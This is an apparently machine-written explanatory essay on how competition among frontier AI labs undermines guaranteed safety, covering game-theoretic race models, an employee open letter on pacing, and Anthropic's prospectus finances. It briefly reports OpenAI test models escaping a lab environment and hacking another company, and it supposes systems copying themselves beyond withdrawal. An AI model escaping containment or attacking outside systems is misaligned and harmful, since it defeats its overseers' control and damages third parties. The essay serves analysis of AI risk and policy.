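# Why competition between frontier AI labs may keep safety from being guaranteed, even when some labs are careful

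## The claim, and what it would mean to guarantee safety

A frontier lab trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A few such labs compete for customers, researchers and capital, while some of their staff warn that future models could help people build weapons, break into important computer systems or escape human control. Researchers who study this competition have long suspected that it works against safety. Each lab might prefer that every lab took more care, yet still have good reasons not to be the one that slows down. If that is right, one lab's care does not make the whole field safe, because that lab and everyone else are still exposed to models built by others.

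As of December 2026, the leading American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their American competitors include Meta and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the leading Chinese developers. The labs are closely matched. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models between November 9 and 18, and that Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in the same period. Parekh's newsletter comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, *AI* (2026), gave the two the same model score and valued each at more than a trillion dollars. The American and Chinese governments can each regulate the labs on their own territory, and each wants its country to lead.

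### Five premises

The argument about these labs rests on five premises.

1. Safeguards cost time, money or performance. Another month of testing is a month without sales, and a filter against dangerous requests also stops some harmless ones. Anthropic's claims for its November model, Claude Fable 5.2, included about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than its predecessor, as TecAdmin reported, which suggests that customers mind them.
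2. Rewards depend on being early or ahead. A lab with a clearly better model attracts the customers and investors who pay for the next one.
3. Much of the harm from a failure falls on people outside the lab.
4. Several labs can each cause that harm without any help from the others.
5. No authority binds them all. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Donald Trump opposed global AI regulation while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

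Together, the premises about cost, reward and harm to outsiders imply that a lab has a reason to take less care than it would if it had no rivals and paid for all the damage itself. They don't show how many labs act on that reason, or how much less care those labs take.

Even without competition, safety is not guaranteed when several labs could each cause a disaster and no authority can compel them all to act safely. Suppose there are five such labs. If four act safely, the outcome still depends on the fifth, which could be careless because it is incompetent or because its leaders sincerely think the danger is small. Competition gives us a reason to expect that at least one lab will be careless, and to doubt that a careful lab will stay careful.

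### What a guarantee would require

Guaranteed safety means that every developer able to build a dangerous system reliably meets an adequate standard. If four out of five labs adopt good safeguards, they lower the risk, perhaps by a lot, but safety is not guaranteed because the fifth lab has not met the standard. Accidents can still happen when safety is guaranteed in this sense, just as airliners occasionally crash even though all airlines have to meet a safety standard.

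A guarantee faces a technical obstacle as well as an institutional one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, notes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet reliability thresholds of that kind. So even a lab working alone and without hurry could not yet fully vouch for its own system. The argument from competition is that even if researchers solved this problem, a lab could still decline to use the solution.

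Under this argument, a careful lab could still influence others. Its example might lead rivals to raise their standards to match, or its models might help others defend themselves against bad ones. Whether either happens is an empirical question, and care alone does not guarantee it.

People often confuse the conclusion that safety isn't guaranteed with two other claims. The first is that competition makes labs take fewer precautions than they would without rivals. Even if this is false, safety may not be guaranteed, because labs can be careless for other reasons. The claim could also be true in a world that stays safe, if labs cut precautions but still take enough.

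The other neighbouring claim, that disaster is likely, is much harder to support. Anyone making it has to estimate how dangerous the systems are, how far the weakest lab falls below the standard, and whether anybody could stop the harm once it began. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat competitive deployment as one of several pathways to catastrophe and insist that each step needs its own argument. Evidence for an early step, such as a rushed release, does not show that the last step will follow.

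For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over several anonymous rounds, in which each expert could read the others' reasons and revise. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts on average gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years (95% interval 12.0 to 21.6), which placed it among the five most severe risks. With practical mitigations in place, five risks stayed above 10%, but competitive dynamics was not one of them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues caution that the figures summarise expert belief. "Catastrophic" also covers a wide range of harms, including a financial loss of more than $100 billion and a million deaths.

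The panel ranks competition among the gravest AI risks but does not call a resulting catastrophe likely. People can still want a guarantee against an outcome they don't expect. Few would board an aircraft with a one-in-six chance of crashing, even though it would probably land safely.

### Harm that falls on others

Economists use the word externality for a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river, where the owner saves the cost of treating the waste and the people downstream suffer the harm. AI had a clear case in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The victim was Hugging Face, a company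 that hosts AI models, which had no say in the test or the safeguards OpenAI chose. OpenAI was also harmed, at least by embarrassment, so the externality was partial, as most are.

Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure. A company has less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. In their example, a system lets people make intimate images of someone without consent, and the developer does not pay for the harm to the victim. They argue that competition adds to the problem, because a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset may face the same choice if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures.

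The passage hedges its main claims with "may" and draws on other people's research without measuring the effect itself. It establishes that the mechanism is credible, but not how large the effect is. Saeri and colleagues offer some support for the part about third parties. Their experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers and to governance bodies such as regulators.

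Externalities and competition are separate problems, though they usually appear together. Even a lab with no rivals would have reason to skimp on precautions that mainly protect people outside the lab. A government could correct that by making the lab pay for the damage. Competition adds the fear of falling behind, and a rule that applies to only one competitor makes that fear worse.

If the harm is severe enough, it is no longer external to the lab that causes it. A system that escaped everyone's control would also harm the people who built it. In game theory terms, what kind of game the labs are playing depends on how much weight they give to this possibility.

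### Two games with different cures

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models. In both, two labs each decide whether to race or to restrain themselves by slowing down and paying for safeguards. Each cell gives lab A's payoff first and lab B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best result for a lab is to race while its rival holds back.

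| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and each gets 2, though each would get 3 if both restrained themselves.

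The assurance game, which some writers call the stag hunt or the trust dilemma, differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that joint restraint is worth more to a lab than racing past a restrained rival.

| Assurance game | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by copying B. The game has two equilibria, one in which both labs restrain themselves and one in which both race. In either, neither lab gains by changing its choice alone. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

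Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining itself. In the assurance game, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for restraint and 2 + 2*p* for racing, so racing is worth 1 more however much A trusts B.

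An assurance game can still end in a race. If the payoff for being the only one to hold back falls from 1 to −5, A needs to be more than 87.5% sure that B will hold back in order to hold back itself. Extra rivals have a similar effect. If A faces four competitors, any one of which can spoil joint restraint, and thinks each has an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all four will is only about 41%. With the original payoffs, A would then race, even though it thinks each rival will probably hold back.

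The two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties for racing that a regulator can enforce. In an assurance game, the labs already want the good outcome and mainly lack trust and credible signs that the others are holding back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that repeated play can bring a prisoner's dilemma closer to an assurance game, because a lab that defects now has to fear retaliation later. It also notes that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma solves the assurance game too, but not the reverse. For a policymaker who cannot tell which game the labs are in, that counts in favour of enforcement, at least before considering its drawbacks. The paper leaves open whether an AI race will produce a collective action problem at all, and how bad one would be.

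*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, are in a trust dilemma because superintelligence is so dangerous. This reasoning holds if the racers believe in the danger. A lab that expects to keep control of its system, or thinks the warnings are overblown, sees a prize with little risk, so its payoffs look like those of a prisoner's dilemma.

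The labs may disagree about this, and one sufficiently confident competitor is enough to make both race. If a lab with assurance payoffs faces a lab with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the second races whatever the first does, and the first responds by racing. This is the only equilibrium.

### What the labs' own employees claim

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies endorsed the argument in a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to back "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the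 frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up.

The letter had 1,134 signatories when it launched on July 28, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a paper from September, gives the number as 1,386. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Gold reported that OpenAI and Anthropic made approving statements to CNN, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

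The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories want the ability to slow down if the need arises, not a stop or a pause. Some headlines made the request sound broader. The signatories also disagree among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than react in a panic.

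Two of the comments fit different games. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, and he hoped that labs would start designing mechanisms voluntarily. His advice suits an assurance game. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote, in a comment quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, that individual companies and countries by default have an interest in accelerating as hard as they can, even if humanity would do better with a slower arrival. Read literally, that comment describes a prisoner's dilemma, which common knowledge would not fix.

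It is just as hard to tell which of the two games governments are playing. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His remark fits both games, since racing is the right reply to a racing rival in either one. To tell them apart, we would need to know what Washington would do if Beijing did pause. By November, Bessent was describing a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents, and an expected exchange of methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such measures build trust and spread information. They could help a good deal if both governments would rather hold back together, but only a little if either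 would exploit the other's restraint.

The labs' employees are good witnesses to the competitive pressure because they know it first hand, but they also have an interest in a story in which nobody in particular is to blame. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, responded to the insiders' warnings by saying that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits. A company caught in an assurance game should welcome a rule that binds its rivals along with itself. If it fights such rules, it either objects to something in their design or wants restraint less than its staff say.

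## How competition lowers the level of safety each lab chooses

Researchers have built several mathematical models of how much care a lab gives up because it has rivals. These models are useful because their builders must state every assumption, so we can change the assumptions one at a time and see which ones the conclusion depends on. The models can't predict what any real lab will do next year.

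### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that economists still cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

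A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much it minds a rival's safe win. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the runner-up trails the leader by Δ. Once the leader has chosen *s*, the runner-up has two options.

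- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, so the runner-up expects (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can undercut the leader. To make up the gap it has to choose a safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's. It then wins, and expects about *s* − Δ.

The runner-up lets the leader win as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader has no reason to be less careful than that, and it would lose if it were more careful. So it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

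With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and an enmity of *e* = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to *s* = 0.4 without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. At *s* = 0.4, the runner-up expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it undercuts or not. If the leader chose *s* = 0.6, the runner-up would undercut it, expecting almost 0.4 from doing so and 0.3 from letting the leader win. The same lead allows only *s* = 0.2 when *e* = 1, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster, but it allows complete safety when *e* = 0.1.

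The leader in this model wants to avoid disaster. Without rivals it would choose *s* = 1, because the only drawback of precautions is that they lower its score in the race. The model also leaves out harm to outsiders, so all of the lost safety comes from competition.

The value of *e* depends on what a disaster would mean for the team. If it would mean the end of humanity, few executives would think a rival's success nearly as bad, and *e* should be small. If it would mean a scandal or a failed product, a firm that expects to go bankrupt if it loses could have an *e* close to 1. Like the choice between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, the value of *e* depends on how dangerous the labs think their technology is.

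Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams into joint projects. Labs could also agree to share the winnings through a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* shows that in theory such clauses can often bring firms to full safety and leave all of them better off, provided they sign before a clear leader emerges. A firm that already expects to win has less to gain from sharing.

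### More teams and more information

A second quantity, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, teams usually differ a lot in capability, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three levels of information. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so its expected payoff rises by *εes*/μ. But with *n* teams, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), so each team chooses that level of safety, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

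In one of the other two cases, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other it knows every team's. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
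| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

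Knowing how capable the teams are can make the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rivals' has to choose one level of safety for all the races it might be in, and in most of them cutting corners would not change who wins. Once a team knows it is weak, it has a reason to risk lower safety for a chance of winning. And when every team knows how capable all the others are, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

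In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research resembled the case in which nobody knows anything. Researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. The leading labs of 2026 release closely matched models within days of each other, which is more like the case where everyone knows everything and Δ is small. Secrecy is not an obvious remedy, because it makes trust and agreements harder, as Armstrong and colleagues note. Each team in the model also chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot watch a rival and respond, which is the main use of information in a longer race.

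### Whether extra competitors make the race worse

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also conclude that more competitors mean more danger, but for a different reason. They model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. When more firms split a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

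In the model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. This can be rational. For example, if five firms compete for a prize worth 200, and each expects to lose 60 from the risk of disaster, whoever causes it, then a one-in-five chance of the prize is worth 40 and each firm expects to lose 20 overall. All five would prefer that nobody raced, but a firm that drops out gives up the 40 and still faces most of the 60. Dziuda gave the same explanation in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that firms that would suffer from a catastrophe anyway may as well take part and hope to win.

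This could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support regulation because limits that apply to all of them would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. On that view, a lab can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to slow down alone.

The critical number of firms also matters for policies that restrict computing power. In the model, AGI always arrives sooner when each firm has more resources. But when there are few firms, extra resources can lower the risk of doom, because the firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical number, extra resources raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few labs, and nobody knows whether the present industry is above or below the critical number.

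By contrast, in an earlier model by one of the three economists (Polborn 2025), two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. All players end up equally reckless even if they value the prize differently, and only the preferences of the player most inclined to recklessness determine which levels of recklessness are equilibria. If this model is right, merging five labs into three might make the labs more reckless, and the merger would do little good if the lab most inclined to recklessness survived it.

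So theory does not settle whether five labs are more dangerous than three. The models' results are more consistent when comparing one lab with two, because a single lab has no competitor to race against.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for somebody else

Competition can also make a lab wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or later. An unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, and the firm responsible pays for only part of the damage. A firm that releases now finds out whether its system is safe and, if its rival has waited, wins a larger share of the market. A firm that waits can get some idea of the danger from beta tests and learn from its rival's experience.

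Choi and colleagues compare how the firms act separately with how they would act if they maximised their joint profits. They assume that an immediate release loses money on average in the first period. If beta tests were perfect, the firms would learn nothing from an early release that they could not learn from testing, so they would wait if they were maximising joint profits. When they decide separately, each may rush its release to get the larger market share, and both can end up releasing too early.

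Labs are more likely to release early when their technology is similar. A head start only helps a lab if its rival will also have a safe product to sell later. When both systems use the same methods, a lab whose own system turns out to be safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, so releasing early takes customers from that rival.

Similarity can also have the opposite effect, making competing firms more cautious than a cartel would be. If both systems are sure to be safe or unsafe together, a firm can learn whether its own system is safe by watching its rival's. When beta tests are poor, each firm may prefer to let the other take the risk, so only one of them releases, or neither does, although their joint profits would be higher if both did.

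Which effect is stronger depends on the risk. As the probability that a system is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to holding back too much. At very high risk, neither would release now, with or without competition. Some early releases result from what Choi and colleagues call FOMO, the fear of missing out. In those cases, each firm rushes because it expects the other to, even though the game also has an equilibrium without a race, much as in an assurance game.

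Choi and colleagues also find the condition under which a monopolist would release its product at the best time for society. The harm the firm does not pay for, divided by the harm it pays for, must equal the benefit to consumers divided by the firm's profit. Suppose a catastrophe costs society 100 and the firm pays 20. The first ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, so the firm chooses the best time if a safe product's benefit to consumers is four times the firm's profit. A regulator could in principle set liability to meet this condition. With two firms that would not be enough, because each would still want the head start.

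The benefit of waiting to learn depends on the model's assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and stop any further harm. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it may fail in the worst cases. If a system escaped and copied itself to other computers, its developer might not be able to withdraw it, and no rival would benefit from the lesson.

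Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, also found mixed results using an evolutionary model, in which developers tend to copy the most successful strategy. When a developer can win the race quickly, those who ignore safety tend to win, which leaves society worse off. When the race is long, society would benefit under some conditions if developers took more risks than they do.

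### A disaster that would hit every lab

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can each change their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

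A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both firms race, the growth rate of their profits is higher by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than if both follow the threshold. Let λ be the risk of disaster per unit of time while they race, which we treat as constant for simplicity. There are three possible outcomes, depending on how λ compares with the growth that a firm would give up.

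- If λ is less than (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. Even if they could make a binding agreement to pace themselves along the threshold, they would not want one.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms would rather pace together, but neither wants to slow down if the other is going to race regardless.
- If λ is more than (1 − *g*)α, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

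With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a risk equivalent to 0.9, in which one firm starts slightly ahead. If the follower is willing to pace, the leader slows down, the follower catches up, and both stay on the threshold permanently. If the follower will race whatever the leader does, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader races for a gain of only 1.5%.

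In the first of these outcomes, the firms move further and further above the threshold as they race. The risk per unit of time is low, but it never goes away, so firms that race forever will eventually have a disaster. They accept this because they give little weight to profits in the distant future and, in the model, consider only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about society's losses would find it easier to pace.

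Faster safety research helps in this model because firms give up less growth by keeping to a threshold that rises quickly. Patience also helps, but neither guarantees that firms will keep to the threshold. If the risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can. If the frontier is already far beyond the threshold, the leader may prefer to keep its lead and accept the risk.

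Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can see its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, after a delay *L*. A firm that breaks the joint pace can then gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the other notices. With *g* = 0.5 and a six-month delay, the lead equals three months of progress at full speed. If the risk is in the middle range and has a low enough ceiling, the firms can sustain pacing only when the delay is short. If the risk is very high, they can sustain it however long the delay is.

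Transparency therefore makes the race safer in this model, but more dangerous in the one by Armstrong and colleagues. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh let the firms respond to each other. A firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and this prospect discourages the rival from doing so. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes a single, final choice, so it has no later response to fear and uses the information only to judge how much risk it has to take. Real labs compete over many generations of AI models, which is a reason to trust the newer result more. That result supports the use of embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's, if they tell rivals about capabilities before deployment. But if one lab expected to win outright with its next AI model, it would have little reason to fear retaliation, and the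 older result would apply again.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

A lab might hurry because it wants its money sooner, because much of the harm would fall on others, or because it wants to beat its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out how much each motive adds in an illustrative scenario. Three labs pass through a takeoff period, which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. If the labs go slower, safety researchers have more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive.

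A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all of them stand to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a valuable business and one of them also wins a commercial prize. A lab that finishes a year ahead of a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win the prize.

Gan asks how much a month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is roughly the probability of catastrophe when both are small. For the three labs together, a month's delay lowers the value of the prize by only 0.25%, because one of them will still win it and they just wait longer for the money. So a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would slow them down as long as another month reduced the hazard by at least 0.25%.

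A lab that chooses alone also considers its chance of winning the prize. By finishing a month sooner, it gains 0.25% from having its money earlier and 2.5% from better odds of winning, or 2.75% in all. The extra danger threatens all three labs' stakes, but the lab counts only its own, which is a third of the total. So it slows down only if a month of delay reduces the hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the reduction the common rule requires.

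| Forces at work | Hazard reduction required per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, externality and contest (three racing labs) | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Discounting and contest | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Discounting and externality | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Discounting only (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

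The racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the common rule. The rule also lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, but the share of that reduction due to the contest depends on whether we remove the contest or the externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and the contest accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. The average of the contest's two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to every private reason to hurry.

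These figures apply to a very dangerous world. The 75% is a judgement rather than a measurement, and comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the externality becomes the larger cause.

The calibration also assumes part of the result. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would. This can show that discounting and the externality alone could not explain such a fast race in such a dangerous world, but not that real labs hurry mostly to beat each other. The labs in the model also get no benefit from the revenue they earn along the way, so they readily accept a takeoff of almost six years. If a common rule could delay the end by at most 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47%.

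In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, according to UChicago News, competitors slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. Gan's labs respond less to a careful rival. If one of the three adopts the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The risk falls to 57%, and that drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. If the prize were smaller, the rivals might even speed up in response to modest restraint.

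Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Audits don't change the value of a month's head start, so the labs keep racing. If audits led every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. If the labs used the same share for safety but also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

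That is still a large gain from safety work alone. The comparison may also understate the value of audits, because the model doesn't include releases that an auditor could delay. An auditor who could hold back an unsafe AI system would also limit speed, but a voluntary accord lets nobody do this if the lab objects.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published all its findings about capabilities immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the shared frontier and raise the danger for all. In practice, labs would publish later and less completely, and foreign rivals could also read what they published.

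### The assumptions behind each answer

| Condition | Competition lowers safety when | Competition does little harm, or helps, when | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead and enmity | The lead is small and labs hate to lose | The lead is large, or losers share in the winnings | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Reward for being early | A head start wins customers or the prize | Late arrivals do as well as early ones | Choi and colleagues; Gan |
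| Learning from a rival's release | Labs can learn enough from their own tests | Their own tests are poor and the systems are similar, so each waits for the other | Choi and colleagues |
| Danger to the labs themselves | It is moderate, and each expects the other to race | It is high enough to make a leader slow down alone | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* |
| View of rivals' progress | Rivals can hide it for a long time | Rivals see it early and can respond | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* |
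| Number of labs | More labs divide the same resources | Extra players make everyone less reckless | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Polborn |

Outsiders can check some of these conditions by counting the labs, comparing the models on sale and following market shares. Several labs compete and the leaders are close together, which fits the pessimistic column fairly well. The value of a head start is harder to judge, but customers' and investors' behaviour gives some evidence of it.

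Other conditions are mostly hidden. Only the labs know how good their unreleased models are and how they divide their computing power, unless they give outsiders access. Nobody can directly measure how much a chief executive would mind losing.

The probability of catastrophe is the hardest quantity to observe, and the models' results depend heavily on it. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10%, far below the 75% in his baseline. He argues that the figure for a fast takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. But if it is below about 12%, discounting and the externality alone are enough to push the labs in his model past the pace he assumed. Someone who believes the survey estimates would therefore expect labs to move that fast even if they gained nothing by being first.

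## What rewards speed inside the leading labs

In theoretical models of AI competition, a faster lab has a better chance of winning a prize. The rewards for speed in a real lab are more ordinary, since a new AI model brings in revenue to pay for computers and gives customers a reason to stay. Outsiders can now see these rewards most clearly at Anthropic, because a company that sells shares to the American public must publish its finances and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November listing, is dated October 26. Google can pay for AI out of its other businesses, so it may feel some of these pressures less.

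### Computing bills

Computing is Anthropic's largest expense, accounting for $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, when revenue was about $4.6 billion, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Revenue rose to about $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*.

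Anthropic's bills will grow too. It rents computing power from SpaceX's AI business, a competitor, and expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036.

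The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that The Wall Street Journal counted $475 billion in computing agreements over the next decade, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion.

Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, but Anthropic pays a fixed price for much of its computing. It warns investors that slow growth could therefore strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

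Even so, these bills don't force Anthropic to release a model next month. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and more cash came in than went out in the first half of 2026. He attributes its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months to an accounting rule, which required Anthropic to revalue notes that were due to become shares because its shares had risen. Anthropic could afford a delay of several months, but it would struggle to afford losing customers for years because it made its commitments on the assumption that revenue would keep growing.

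### Customers and short leads

The Los Angeles Times reported that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and that neither had a long-term contract. The New Republic puts their current share at about a fifth and says many people believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft. Both companies also develop AI models, so they could replace Anthropic's models with their own.

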